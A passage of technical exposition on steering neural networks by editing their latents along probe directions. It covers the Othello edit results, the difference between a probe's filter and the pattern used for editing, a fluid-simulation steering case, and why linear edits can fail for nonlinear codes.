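In Othello, edits based on linear and MLP probes both worked. Nanda and colleagues changed the state of one square in the latents and compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. When the altered board had one disc's colour flipped, the predictions contained 2.72 errors on average without an edit to the latents. Adding the linear probe's vector for "mine" or "theirs" at each layer reduced this to 0.10, compared with 0.12 for Li and colleagues' repeated gradient steps through an MLP probe.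 For removing a disc, the figures were 0.02 and 0.11. These results show that the network uses the board state. The linear result also depends on coding discs as "mine" or "theirs", because a fixed vector for "black" would have to reverse its meaning every turn.

The probe's weight vector isn't always the best direction to add to the activations. If h₁ = f + A and h₂ = A, where f is frequency and A is amplitude, moving along the filter (1, −1) far enough to raise the frequency by δ also lowers the amplitude by δ/2. Adding δ along the pattern (1, 0) raises the frequency by the same amount without changing the amplitude.

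Large edits can have less simple effects. *Physics Steering* (2025) added a direction for vortices to the latents of a network that simulates fluids. Pressure and velocity changed together in a way that looked physically plausible, but the direction did not simply strengthen vortices when added and weaken them when subtracted.

For some codes, there is no fixed vector that can be added to the latents to change a parameter. When the latents are A cos φ and A sin φ, raising the amplitude A means moving away from the origin, in a direction that depends on the phase φ. The gradient of a good MLP probe points in that direction. Even a perfect linear probe doesn't guarantee a good edit. With h = (z, 10z²), raising z from 0 to 1 along the probe's direction gives the latents (1, 0), but the network itself would produce (1, 10). The later layers receive a combination they have never processed, so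 their response may tell us little about how they normally use z.
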